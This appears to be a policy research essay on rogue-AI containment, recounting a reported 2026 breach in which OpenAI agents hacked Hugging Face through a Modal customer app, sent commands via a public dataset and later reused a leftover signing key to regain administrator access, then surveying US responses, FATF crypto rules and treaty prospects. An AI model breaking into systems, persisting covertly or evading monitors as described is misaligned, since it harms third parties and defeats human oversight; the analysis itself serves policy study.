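The agents used some computing outside OpenAI without renting it. They broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also used free services, including a public Hugging Face dataset, which they used to send commands. OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no payments and no foreign hosts. Identity checks for renting GPUs, frozen stablecoins or a ban on distributing open weights would not have prevented the intrusion.

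On July 19, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. Shutting down every copy of an AI may therefore not be enough if it has left keys where another AI can find them.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, thinks the next such incident could last much longer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra predicted in late August that within six months the most advanced agents could probably maintain a hidden, persistent presence inside an AI company. This is a personal forecast, and Cotra notes that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide. But if it is right, the most useful haven for a rogue AI may be the company that built it, which already has the chips and pays for the electricity. Restrictions on offshore exchanges and GPU markets wouldn't affect an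 AI operating there.

Controls inside the company might prevent such a breach. OpenAI has since introduced a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

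The objection that activity will just move elsewhere hardly applies to an alarm inside OpenAI, which works whether or not any other country has one. It is a serious objection to a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, described in the same article, for AI chips that run only with valid authorization. Countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate, because users could otherwise buy chips that don't require authorization.

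### What Washington did

The main Senate inquiries began on September 10, seven weeks after the disclosure. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, announced an investigation. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Hawley's letter also raised the issue of who is liable when AI goes rogue, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

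ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) links the inquiries to both the breach and the resignation that week of an Anthropic researcher, who said the leading companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Hawley's letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

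President Trump met the leaders of the AI industry that same day and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). According to Zachary Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Axios, 2026), the one-page document made self-regulation Washington's official response and mentioned future laws only vaguely.

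Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day, but Altman declined to attend. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Another bill, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had earlier announced a much stricter bill that would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a regulator set safety rules.

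On October 4, Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to lead a task force on AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC was also investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

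The Accord had no deadlines until December 3. Each signatory has now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. But the promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

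| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Senate inquiries | Requests for information | OpenAI |
| September | Bills on liability, testing and a pause | None unless Congress passes them | Developers, and users under the liability bill |
| September 29 | California lawsuit | Binding if the court grants the order | OpenAI |
| September 29 | White House Accord | Voluntary | Developers, including Nvidia |
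| September 30 | Senate hearing | None | Mainly developers |
| October | FTC subpoenas | Binding duty to supply information, but no new safety rule | Developers |
| December 3 | Deadlines for auditors and controls | Voluntary | The Accord's signatories |

None of these measures restricts payments, rented computing or open weights. The export rule of November 19 binds companies that supply computing, but it targets Chinese customers, not rogue AI.

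### Two different claims about China

At the hearing, the Republican senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing American development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not adopt similar limits. Rick Scott, another Republican, repeatedly brought up the threat from the Chinese Communist Party.

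Ernst and Peters were worried about competitive disadvantage. Their remarks sound like the futility argument, but that argument predicts displacement, and competitive disadvantage can happen even if nothing moves. China would continue what it was already doing while the United States did less.

Suppose American and Chinese laboratories each run 100 dangerous tests a year, and an American rule cuts the American number to 50. If nothing else changes, the world total falls from 200 to 150 and the leakage rate is zero, but China's share of the tests rises from 50% to 67%. If 40 of the 50 canceled tests move to another country, the leakage rate is 80% and the world total falls only to 190. Peters's worry applies to the first case, in which the rule works as intended.

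The argument that a restriction would make the United States lose its lead is closer to what Hirschman called jeopardy than to futility. It can be a good reason to reject a restriction, but it isn't a reason to think the restriction won't reduce accidents. The incidents that worried Congress came from American companies, so a rule binding those companies would cover the known sources. The companies couldn't easily escape the rule by moving their work abroad, since American cloud companies own most of the world's advanced AI computing.

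The two claims also need different evidence. Showing displacement requires finding the haven and measuring its prices and capacity, while showing a disadvantage requires estimating how much a rule would slow American developers and what China would do with the extra time. Nobody at the hearing seems to have offered either estimate.

Ernst was arguing against a pause, but also wanted to strengthen safeguards. Some safeguards, such as requirements to report incidents or investigate alarms, would probably take very little of a developer's time. Others might slow development more. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, told the senators to preserve people's ability to inspect models' reasoning, and said that one OpenAI model had already reasoned partly in a form that people couldn't fully understand. If models work better that way, a company required to keep their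 reasoning readable could fall behind a competitor that wasn't.

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. This is a good reply to anyone who expects China to become a haven for rogue AI, because the Chinese government has strong reasons to shut such agents down. It is a weaker reply to Peters, because China could suppress rogue agents at home and still be a dangerous competitor that develops advanced AI as fast as possible.

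### Other explanations for the weak response

If arguments about China decided the outcome, there should be signs that officials considered binding rules and dropped them for that reason. There is some evidence of this. Roll Call reports that Trump and other Republicans had urged restraint on regulation to compete with China, and most Republicans on the subcommittee took a similar position. But several other explanations fit the same facts.

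The administration already preferred voluntary measures before the breach. On May 5, it made agreements with several leading developers that gave the government early access to new models. According to the consulting firm EY, it then shelved a draft executive order after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about innovation. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed another version on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy. The September Accord continued this approach. Competition with China may have helped shape it, so existing policy and competition overlap as explanations. The senators' arguments on September 30 came too late to explain the accord, which was signed the day before.

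Congress has struggled to regulate technology even when China had little to do with it. A bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled, according to ABC News. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended AI safeguards and at least $32 billion in spending, but Congress did little to follow up. Given this record, Congress would probably have passed no new law in the two months after the hearing even if no one had made an argument about China.

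**Industry influence.** The Straits Times reports that AI executives and investors made some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million that year. The companies also got an agreement that left most of the work to them. However, the donations came before the breach and don't show what the donors obtained. The industry also wasn't united. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start", and OpenAI said it wanted federal legislation to raise safety standards.

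The agents stole code and some data, but nobody died and no bank or hospital closed. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots", and Hawley had to describe imaginary attacks on an emergency room and a bank to explain what was at stake. A more damaging incident could have produced a stronger response despite the same worries about China. But many people were already concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken before the hearing, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

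Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". An administration that can't agree on a rule may settle for a voluntary pledge because it doesn't have to resolve the disagreement first.

The evidence isn't enough to rank these explanations, but existing policy seems the strongest because it was in place before the breach and changed so little afterwards. A simpler explanation also applies to payments, computing and open weights: the agents didn't buy cryptocurrency, rent GPUs or download a forbidden model, so the breach gave lawmakers little reason to restrict any of these. Witnesses at the hearing made proposals about testing, monitoring, liability and sharing information, and hardly anyone was proposing restrictions that futility arguments could have blocked.

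The campaign against Chinese models began before the breach, so the breach did not cause it. Commerce officials were already considering measures against Chinese laboratories in 2025. On June 4, 2026, a month before the agents escaped, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI security. One lawmaker warned about coding tools built on foreign models that Americans "cannot fully vet", according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the hearing that policymakers were increasingly interested in where AI models come from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on American models, so the breach was a poor argument for banning Chinese ones.

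Washington has been willing to impose some AI restrictions despite competition with China. The administration preferred voluntary promises from American developers, but it imposed November's binding export rule at a cost to American chip suppliers. The argument about China seems to have influenced whom the government restricted more than whether it was willing to restrict anyone, because it favors rules that slow Chinese developers and counts against rules that slow American ones.

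### How the ban on foreign bribery survived

The United States faced a similar argument in the 1970s, when investigations that grew out of Watergate exposed bribery by American companies abroad. More than 400 companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Other major exporting countries had no comparable law, and some, including Germany, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.

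Opponents of the ban on bribery by American companies could argue that officials who wanted bribes would get them from European or Japanese companies instead (displacement), and that American companies would lose the contracts (competitive disadvantage). Both claims were plausible, because a foreign competitor could pay the bribe that an American company now had to refuse.

Congress kept the ban on foreign bribery anyway. In 1988 it softened the law in response to business complaints and asked the president to seek similar rules from other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 1997, more than 30 countries signed an OECD convention requiring them to make foreign bribery a crime. American companies that had complained about unfair competition now had a reason to want the same law for their competitors.

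The argument never went away completely. In February 2025, Trump paused new enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, arguing that it harmed American competitiveness. But the United States had kept the restriction long enough for other countries to adopt it too.

The bribery scandal differed from the Hugging Face breach in ways that made a binding law more likely. Hundreds of companies had admitted to making deliberate payments, and Watergate had left Congress eager to punish abuses of power. The 2026 breach happened when one company's test went wrong, and the company said it had already fixed many of the problems. It took 20 years for the bribery law to lead to an international agreement. Bribery continued during that time, but a rogue AI could also copy itself during a similar delay.

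## How did financial rules come to reach offshore exchanges?

A country that makes its banks identify their customers loses some business to countries that don't. In response, the G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering and check whether countries follow them. The standards have covered cryptocurrency businesses since 2018, and in October 2026 several large offshore exchanges stopped serving at least some of their customers in Russia and Belarus. FATF's standards were only part of the reason, because American prosecutors and European sanctions had also made such customers risky to keep.

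### How FATF puts pressure on governments

FATF's standards aren't legally binding. Its main tool is mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine a government's laws and how well they work, then publish ratings. FATF also keeps a public "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them and a public "black list" of countries that aren't cooperating (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*).

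The grey list's effect depends on how foreign banks respond, because the list itself doesn't forbid any transaction. A small country's banks usually can't send dollars or euros abroad themselves, so they hold accounts at large international banks, called correspondent banks, which make the payments for them. When a country is added to the grey list, its banks become riskier and more expensive to serve. Some correspondents add checks, while others reduce credit or end the relationship.

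Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Leaving the list restored only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Earlier research is less consistent. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) also found that listing reduces inflows, but a 2009 study of 38 tax havens found little effect on their share of world finance. Lagarda and Verastegui think older studies missed the effect partly because they used annual data. They also warn that their own results measure the financial cost of listing, not whether it reduces money laundering.

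Governments seem to respond to the pressure. In 2000 and 2001, FATF put 23 countries and territories on an earlier blacklist, and by 2006 it had removed them all after they changed their laws. This method doesn't need a haven's consent because it hurts the haven's own banks and businesses, which then have a reason to ask their government for stricter rules.

### The crypto standards

In October 2018, almost ten years after Bitcoin began, FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses. It added the details in June 2019. The standards require governments to license or register exchanges and similar firms, supervise them, and make them identify customers and watch for suspicious payments. A government may ban such businesses instead.

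The standards include the "travel rule", which already applied to bank transfers. If a customer of one exchange sends cryptocurrency to a customer of another, the first exchange must collect details of both people and pass them on with the transfer. This puts an exchange that doesn't collect names at a disadvantage, because exchanges that obey the rule can't easily deal with it. The rule doesn't cover transfers between two private wallets, because no company handles them.

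FATF's standards left a large gap for offshore exchanges. *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (FATF, 2026) explains that a country must license exchanges created there but may choose whether to license foreign ones that serve its residents. An exchange could therefore incorporate somewhere with weak supervision and sell to customers almost anywhere. FATF acknowledges that this flexibility allows regulatory arbitrage.

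Offshore exchanges have exploited the gap. According to FATF (2026), some tell customers to hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or to give false information. Others open accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary customers, a version of the nested trading that Suex relied on. Offshore exchanges can also charge less because they spend less on compliance. In 2026, only 43 of the 114 countries that answered a question about licensing rules required at least some foreign exchanges to have a license.

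### How many countries comply?

FATF surveys its network of 205 countries and territories every year. The table shows their progress by 2026. The number of countries varies by question because FATF did not ask every country every question.

| Step | Countries that had taken it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed the risks of cryptocurrency | 124 of 145 | 86% |
| Passed a travel rule | 91 of 109 | 83% |
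| Required exchanges to have a license or registration | 95 of 130 | 73% |
| Licensed or registered at least one | 76 of 130 | 58% |
| Taken any supervisory action over the travel rule | 36 of 109 | 33% |

The travel rule figures make progress look much greater than it is because they leave out 58 countries that did not answer the survey, and FATF assumes those countries have made no progress. The 91 countries with a travel rule make up 44% of the whole network, and the 36 that have acted on it make up 18%. Part of the shortfall is harmless, since 21 countries told FATF they ban crypto businesses completely and so have no use for a travel rule.

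These answers are also self-reported, and some countries said they had inspected exchanges although they had never licensed one. FATF's evaluators, who are stricter, had rated 52 of 149 countries compliant or largely compliant with the crypto standards by April 2026, compared with 13 of 54 in 2022. They rated 33 countries non-compliant.

Even a good rating is weak evidence of what happens inside an exchange, because it measures whether a country has the required laws and powers. The Bahamas, the only country with a perfect rating, received it in 2022, the year that FTX, a huge exchange based there, collapsed after its managers misused customers' money. FATF's rules target money laundering and were not designed to catch that fraud, but supervisors had the right powers and evidently did not look very closely.

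Coverage looks better when measured by market size. FATF lists 69 countries that account for about 97% of the world's cryptocurrency market. All but five of them (Colombia, Kenya, Panama, Ukraine and Vietnam) told FATF that they license crypto businesses or ban them. Seychelles, where many offshore exchanges are incorporated, now has a licensing law and a travel rule, and evaluators rated it largely compliant in 2026.

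### How American prosecutors reached foreign exchanges

The United States enforced its own law without waiting for Seychelles to act. That law requires an exchange with American customers to have controls against money laundering, wherever it is incorporated. Prosecutors could therefore charge a foreign exchange and its managers if they could show that Americans were using it.

BitMEX, an exchange incorporated in Seychelles, was the first major target. In October 2020, prosecutors charged its three founders and an early employee. They said one founder had boasted that he could bribe the authorities in Seychelles for "a coconut". BitMEX soon brought forward its deadline for verifying every customer's identity. In 2021, the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle civil charges, and the founders pleaded guilty the following year.

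Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, had long avoided naming a headquarters. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to American charges that included sanctions violations, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and later spent four months in prison.

In January 2025, KuCoin's operator admitted running an unlicensed money transfer business and agreed to pay more than $297 million, according to 蕃新聞's *KuCoin終止俄羅斯、白俄羅斯服務 繼MEXC、Bitget後又一交易所撤出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. KuCoin had to leave the American market for at least two years, and its two founders gave up any role in running it.

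Pressure from a few large markets changed how exchanges treated customers everywhere. An exchange can't reliably turn Americans away unless it knows who all of its customers are, so BitMEX ended up checking the identities of people who had never been to the United States. Binance began checking all its customers' identities in August 2021, when it was facing warnings from regulators in several countries.

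However, prosecutors took about six years after each of these exchanges opened to bring a criminal case against it, and by then it had millions of customers or billions of dollars in trading. The deterrent also depends on who is in office. President Trump pardoned the BitMEX founders in March 2025 and Zhao that October, and the Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team in April 2025.

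An exchange that has no American customers is harder to prosecute, but the United States can still threaten it with secondary sanctions. The best example is from December 2023, when the US government announced that foreign banks could lose their accounts at American banks if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Over the following months, banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates delayed or refused many Russian payments, even though their governments had not joined the sanctions.

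The threat worked because those banks needed dollars more than they needed Russian customers. It has much less effect on a business like Grinex, which had no dollar accounts to lose and existed largely to serve people under sanctions.

### From one exchange to a whole industry

Western governments at first sanctioned Russian crypto services one at a time, and customers moved to services not yet on the list. The governments gradually widened their targets, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. The table shows the main steps. Its description of the July 2026 measures comes from *21st package of sanctions*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

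| Date | Government | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US and Britain | Sanctions on Garantex | One exchange |
| February 2025 | EU | Sanctions on Garantex | One exchange |
| August 2025 | US | Sanctions on Grinex, A7 and the issuer of A7A5 | A network of linked companies |
| October 2025 | EU | Ban on all transactions in A7A5 | A token, whoever handles it |
| April 2026 | EU | Ban on dealing with Russian and Belarusian crypto providers | Two countries' whole industries |
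| May 2026 | Britain | Sanctions on the A7 network and exchanges including HTX | A network and a large global exchange |
| July 2026 | EU | Ban on 14 more platforms, and a new power to ban all of a third country's crypto providers | Potentially any haven |

Grinex had traded for months before any government named it, but the April 2026 ban bars European firms from using a Russian exchange from the day it opens. The ban also covers "mirror" and "successor" versions of blocked services, according to BeInCrypto's *EU’s 20th Sanctions Package Targets Entire Russian Crypto Sector Starting May 2026*. European firms still have to recognize successors that hide their origins.

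Crypto providers could get around a ban on Russian providers by registering in Kyrgyzstan or Dubai, so the EU added a new power in July. According to Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*, the EU can now prohibit its companies from dealing with any crypto business established in a country it designates. The European Commission calls this a deterrent for countries that host platforms used to evade sanctions. The EU had apparently not used the power by the end of October.

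Such a ban would hurt honest exchanges in the designated country as well as guilty ones. This would give the honest exchanges a reason to press their government to act, much as FATF's grey list does with banks. But the ban could also be unfair to them, and it might push a country with few ties to Europe closer to Russia.

FATF's 97% figure leaves out four of the six countries where the 14 platforms are based: Georgia, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus. Only the other two, Panama and the United Arab Emirates, are among FATF's 69 main markets. The four handle a tiny share of world trading, but that can be enough for people trying to evade sanctions. The Emirates also reported taking every step in FATF's survey, yet sanctioned platforms still operated there.

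Russia meets some of FATF's standards on paper. FATF suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia still answers the survey, and reported that it licenses or registers crypto businesses, inspects them, takes enforcement action and is working on a travel rule. FATF requires countries to enforce only UN sanctions, so none of these measures obliges a Russian exchange to respect American or European ones. A country can therefore adopt FATF's standards against money laundering and remain a haven from other sanctions.

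### The withdrawals of October 2026

Bitget was the first offshore exchange to leave Russia and Belarus in October. The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchanges Bitget, MEXC End Services for Customers in Russia and Belarus* (2026) reports that Bitget added Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan to its list of prohibited countries and stopped affected customers from opening new trades on October 18. MEXC announced its withdrawal on October 20. KuCoin, which has about 45 million users worldwide and handles about $1.2 billion in trades a day, followed on October 29, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026).

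Kommersant's *Криптобиржа KuCoin запретила операции для клиентов из России и Белоруссии* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, adds HTX to the list. In September, the four exchanges together accounted for about 17% of turnover at the world's largest exchanges.

It isn't clear how complete these withdrawals were. Bitget said it was closing only some accounts, as a one-time measure. MEXC told customers that accounts without an official notice were unaffected, according to EconoTimes' *MEXC Plans Service Exit for Notified Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). KuCoin announced that it was ending all services in both countries, but told customers who had not received a notice that they didn't need to do anything. KuCoin did not publish how many accounts were affected.

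Kommersant attributes the withdrawals to the EU's July package and the exchanges' fear of being sanctioned themselves. The timing fits, since it is unlikely that several competitors gave up the same customers in the same month by coincidence. Britain had also sanctioned HTX in May, which showed that a large international exchange could become a target.

But KuCoin cited legal and regulatory requirements without naming a law. It also had reason to be careful because its exclusion from the American market could end as early as January 2027, and new accusations of helping Russia would make it harder to return. Sanctions on Russia don't straightforwardly explain Bitget's decision to bar Kazakhstan either. Kazakhstan licenses exchanges itself, so Bitget may have been responding to Kazakh rules, or to Russians who used Kazakh accounts.

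The exchanges may also have influenced one another. When Bitget left, some of its Russian customers would have looked for another large exchange, and whichever one accepted them would have attracted more attention from regulators. Bitget's exit may therefore have made it more dangerous for other exchanges to keep serving Russians, although businesses that stay open to restricted customers usually benefit when a competitor leaves.

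No good public measurement yet shows where the customers went, so the leakage rate is unknown. A VPN apparently doesn't get around Bitget's block, according to the headline of The New Voice of Ukraine's *Major crypto exchange Bitget begins blocking Russian and Belarusian accounts* (2026). That makes sense if Bitget checked customers' identity documents as well as their internet addresses. Identity checks introduced to satisfy regulators elsewhere would then have let it exclude Russians too.

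Customers who lost their accounts could try another foreign exchange or one of the Moscow services that took over some of Garantex's business. A company that needs to pay a foreign supplier can hire a middleman. For OCCRP's *There Will Be No Trace*, published in June 2026, a reporter posed as a Russian businessman who wanted to pay a German drone maker without its bank noticing where the money came from. A payment agent on Telegram agreed to arrange it.

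Russia is also building a legal alternative at home. In December 2025, its central bank proposed letting ordinary people buy limited amounts of cryptocurrency through licensed Russian intermediaries. These intermediaries could serve many of the customers foreign exchanges reject, and would answer to a regulator with no interest in enforcing Western sanctions. They would be less useful for paying suppliers abroad.

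Private firms told FATF that sanctions evaders had been moving from domestic exchanges to global ones, private dealers and stablecoins. If so, the October withdrawals closed part of a route that earlier sanctions had led more evaders to use. The withdrawals probably inconvenienced ordinary Russian traders more than professional evaders, who can afford middlemen and false documents.

### What made it possible

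The rules spread partly because crypto businesses need dollars, so banks and stablecoin issuers that obey American law can cut off exchanges that don't. But every use of this power encourages people to build a substitute, as Russia did with A7A5. FATF describes a similar case in Cambodia, where a financial group that laundered money for scammers launched its own dollar token after a stablecoin issuer froze $29 million of its money. The group advertised the token as impossible to freeze.

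Large exchanges also wanted legal customers. KuCoin and Bitget could earn far more from the rest of the world than from Russia and Belarus, so a European or American ban would have hurt them much more than closing those accounts. Garantex and Grinex kept serving Russians, who made up most of their business. This is probably why an unused EU power and a few sanctions influenced the global exchanges within months, while years of designations had not changed the Russian ones.

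The same pressure has little effect when no company is seeking customers. FATF's standards apply to decentralized finance, in which software replaces the exchange, only if somebody controls the software. Only four countries require such services to be licensed or registered, two have issued a license or registration, and one has taken enforcement action. PISM finds that sanctions work increasingly well against centralized businesses but remain weak against decentralized networks.

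Finally, FATF already had 29 years of experience, a network of evaluators and a list that banks took seriously, so in 2018 it could extend an existing standard instead of negotiating a treaty. Its meetings and channels also help regulators work together. In one case that FATF cites, regulators in the Cayman Islands and Abu Dhabi shared information about a crypto business, found unlicensed activity across both places and canceled its registration.

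Because FATF already existed, countries agreed on the rules much faster than they enforced them. FATF went from the first amendment to the detailed rules in eight months. Seven years later, most countries that had adopted the travel rule had never taken action against an exchange for breaking it.

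## Could AI restrictions become international after an incident?

A country that lets anonymous customers rent its GPUs takes on more of the risk itself than one that shelters money launderers. The victims of the crimes behind laundered money usually live elsewhere, but a rogue AI could attack local banks and hospitals as easily as foreign ones. That is a good reason to expect governments to agree on common rules after a serious incident. But a small haven might still refuse, because it would keep all the income from hosting and suffer only a small part of the world's losses.

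### When a haven has reason to cooperate

A government that cares only about its own country's interests should stop hosting anonymous customers if:

own expected loss from hosting + penalty for refusing > income from hosting

A haven's expected loss is the extra chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do to the haven. Suppose a small country earns $50 million a year from anonymous GPU rentals. The rentals raise the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, and $2 billion of the damage would fall on that country. Its expected loss is $20 million a year, leaving a net gain of $30 million, while the world's expected loss is $10 billion a year.

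Other countries could persuade the haven to close by threatening a penalty worth more than $30 million a year, such as lost access to chips or banks. If the haven's government thought there was only a 50% chance they would follow through, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million a year. They could also pay the haven to close, which would cost far less than $10 billion but would give other countries a reason to open havens of their own.

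Even without a penalty, an incident might persuade the haven to stop hosting by raising its government's estimate of the risk. If the government came to think that hosting added three percentage points of risk instead of one, its expected loss would rise to $60 million, and it would do better to stop.

What other havens do also matters, as the table shows.

| Situation | Income from hosting | Expected loss avoided by closing | Penalty needed |
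|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have nowhere else to go | $50 million | $20 million | Over $30 million |
| 90% of the business would move to another haven | $50 million | $2 million | Over $48 million |
| Other havens have closed, tripling its business and the risk | $150 million | $60 million | Over $90 million |

A haven that closes to this business gains little safety if most of the business would move elsewhere, so its government can also argue that restrictions are futile. The last haven is the most expensive to persuade because it has the most customers to lose. But by then more countries can join in penalizing it, and they have only one haven to watch.

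The United States and China would each bear a much larger share of a worldwide disaster than a small haven would, so they have more reason to restrict AI on their own. But they also have more to gain from AI, and each worries about falling behind the other. They may be in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each would accept limits as long as the other obeyed them too. The obstacle would then be trust, and inspections could help. But if each would rather ignore the limits whatever the other does, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections would only confirm that both were breaking the rules. The senators' worry that China would not pause is consistent with either game.

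### Which rules need every country?

Eliminating a rogue AI would require stopping it everywhere, because one viable haven would be enough to preserve it. Eradicating smallpox had the same requirement, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Removing a published model from the internet is even harder, because anyone with a copy on a hard drive can upload it again.

Countries could reduce the number of rogue AI copies without every country taking part. If the countries with most of the world's rentable GPUs took down rogue AIs promptly, the remaining havens could host only as many copies as their own GPUs could run.

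A limit on new advanced chips would require the fewest governments to cooperate. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore together restrict most of the world's supply of new chips, though not the chips that customers already own.

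China is trying to build its own supply of chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy and were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China catches up, an agreement on chips will also need its consent.

### What earlier crises produced

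*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the most developed case that a disaster could lead to common rules. It argues that better summits won't produce binding agreements because the main countries don't want such agreements. The United States can regulate its own companies if it chooses, so it has no incentive to let a treaty regulate them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Smaller countries want access to the technology and fear that strict rules would cost them investment.

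A crisis could lead to international AI restrictions by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. It also temporarily concentrates authority, making it harder for opponents to block decisions. But the opportunity fades as attention moves on and interest groups regain influence.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and adopted the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and understood how the panic was spreading.

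The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 is closer to a rogue AI incident because the program copied itself. Within a day, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to very little international governance because no international body had the authority or a plan to respond.

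COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet it led to few binding international rules. Governments disputed where the virus came from, hoarded vaccines and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce its advice.

From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it does undeniable harm, affects all the major powers equally, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Three cases are too few to test these conditions, especially since the conditions come from the same cases. Equal harm may not be necessary, since banks in China, Canada and Australia came through the financial crisis largely intact, but all three countries follow Basel III.

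Blame doesn't always prevent agreement either. The Soviet Union was responsible for the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, but by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994. Governments may agree faster on sharing warnings than on how each must run its industry.

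The Hugging Face breach met few of these conditions, since an American company's agents attacked another American company and did limited damage. A rogue AI with copies on several continents would look more like a shared threat, but governments could still argue about whose fault it was. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the commercial American models set up copies of an open-weight model rather than of themselves. If an American model did this outside a test, using a Chinese open-weight model, Washington could blame the company that published the weights and Beijing could blame the company that lost control of its agent.

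### Rules written before the crisis

Responding quickly matters more with a rogue AI than with most international problems. In the earlier worked example, the population in havens grew by 4% a day, doubling about every 18 days. If havens had unlimited room, it could grow more than a thousandfold during six months of negotiation.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance. They cite an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The draft was ready years before countries had the political will to adopt it in Kigali in 2016. A draft on AI would settle the main duties and technical terms, leave some parts adjustable to suit the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. It would also name "red lines", unacceptable risks or actions that would trigger an agreed response.

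For a rogue AI, such an agreement might require hosts to shut down a program within hours of receiving evidence that it was a copy. Hosts and governments would have to trust whoever supplied the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest government AI safety institutes, which already test models for dangers, and would give them formal powers in a crisis. China was not a founding member of the international network of these institutes, so a warning from the network might carry less weight in Beijing than in London.

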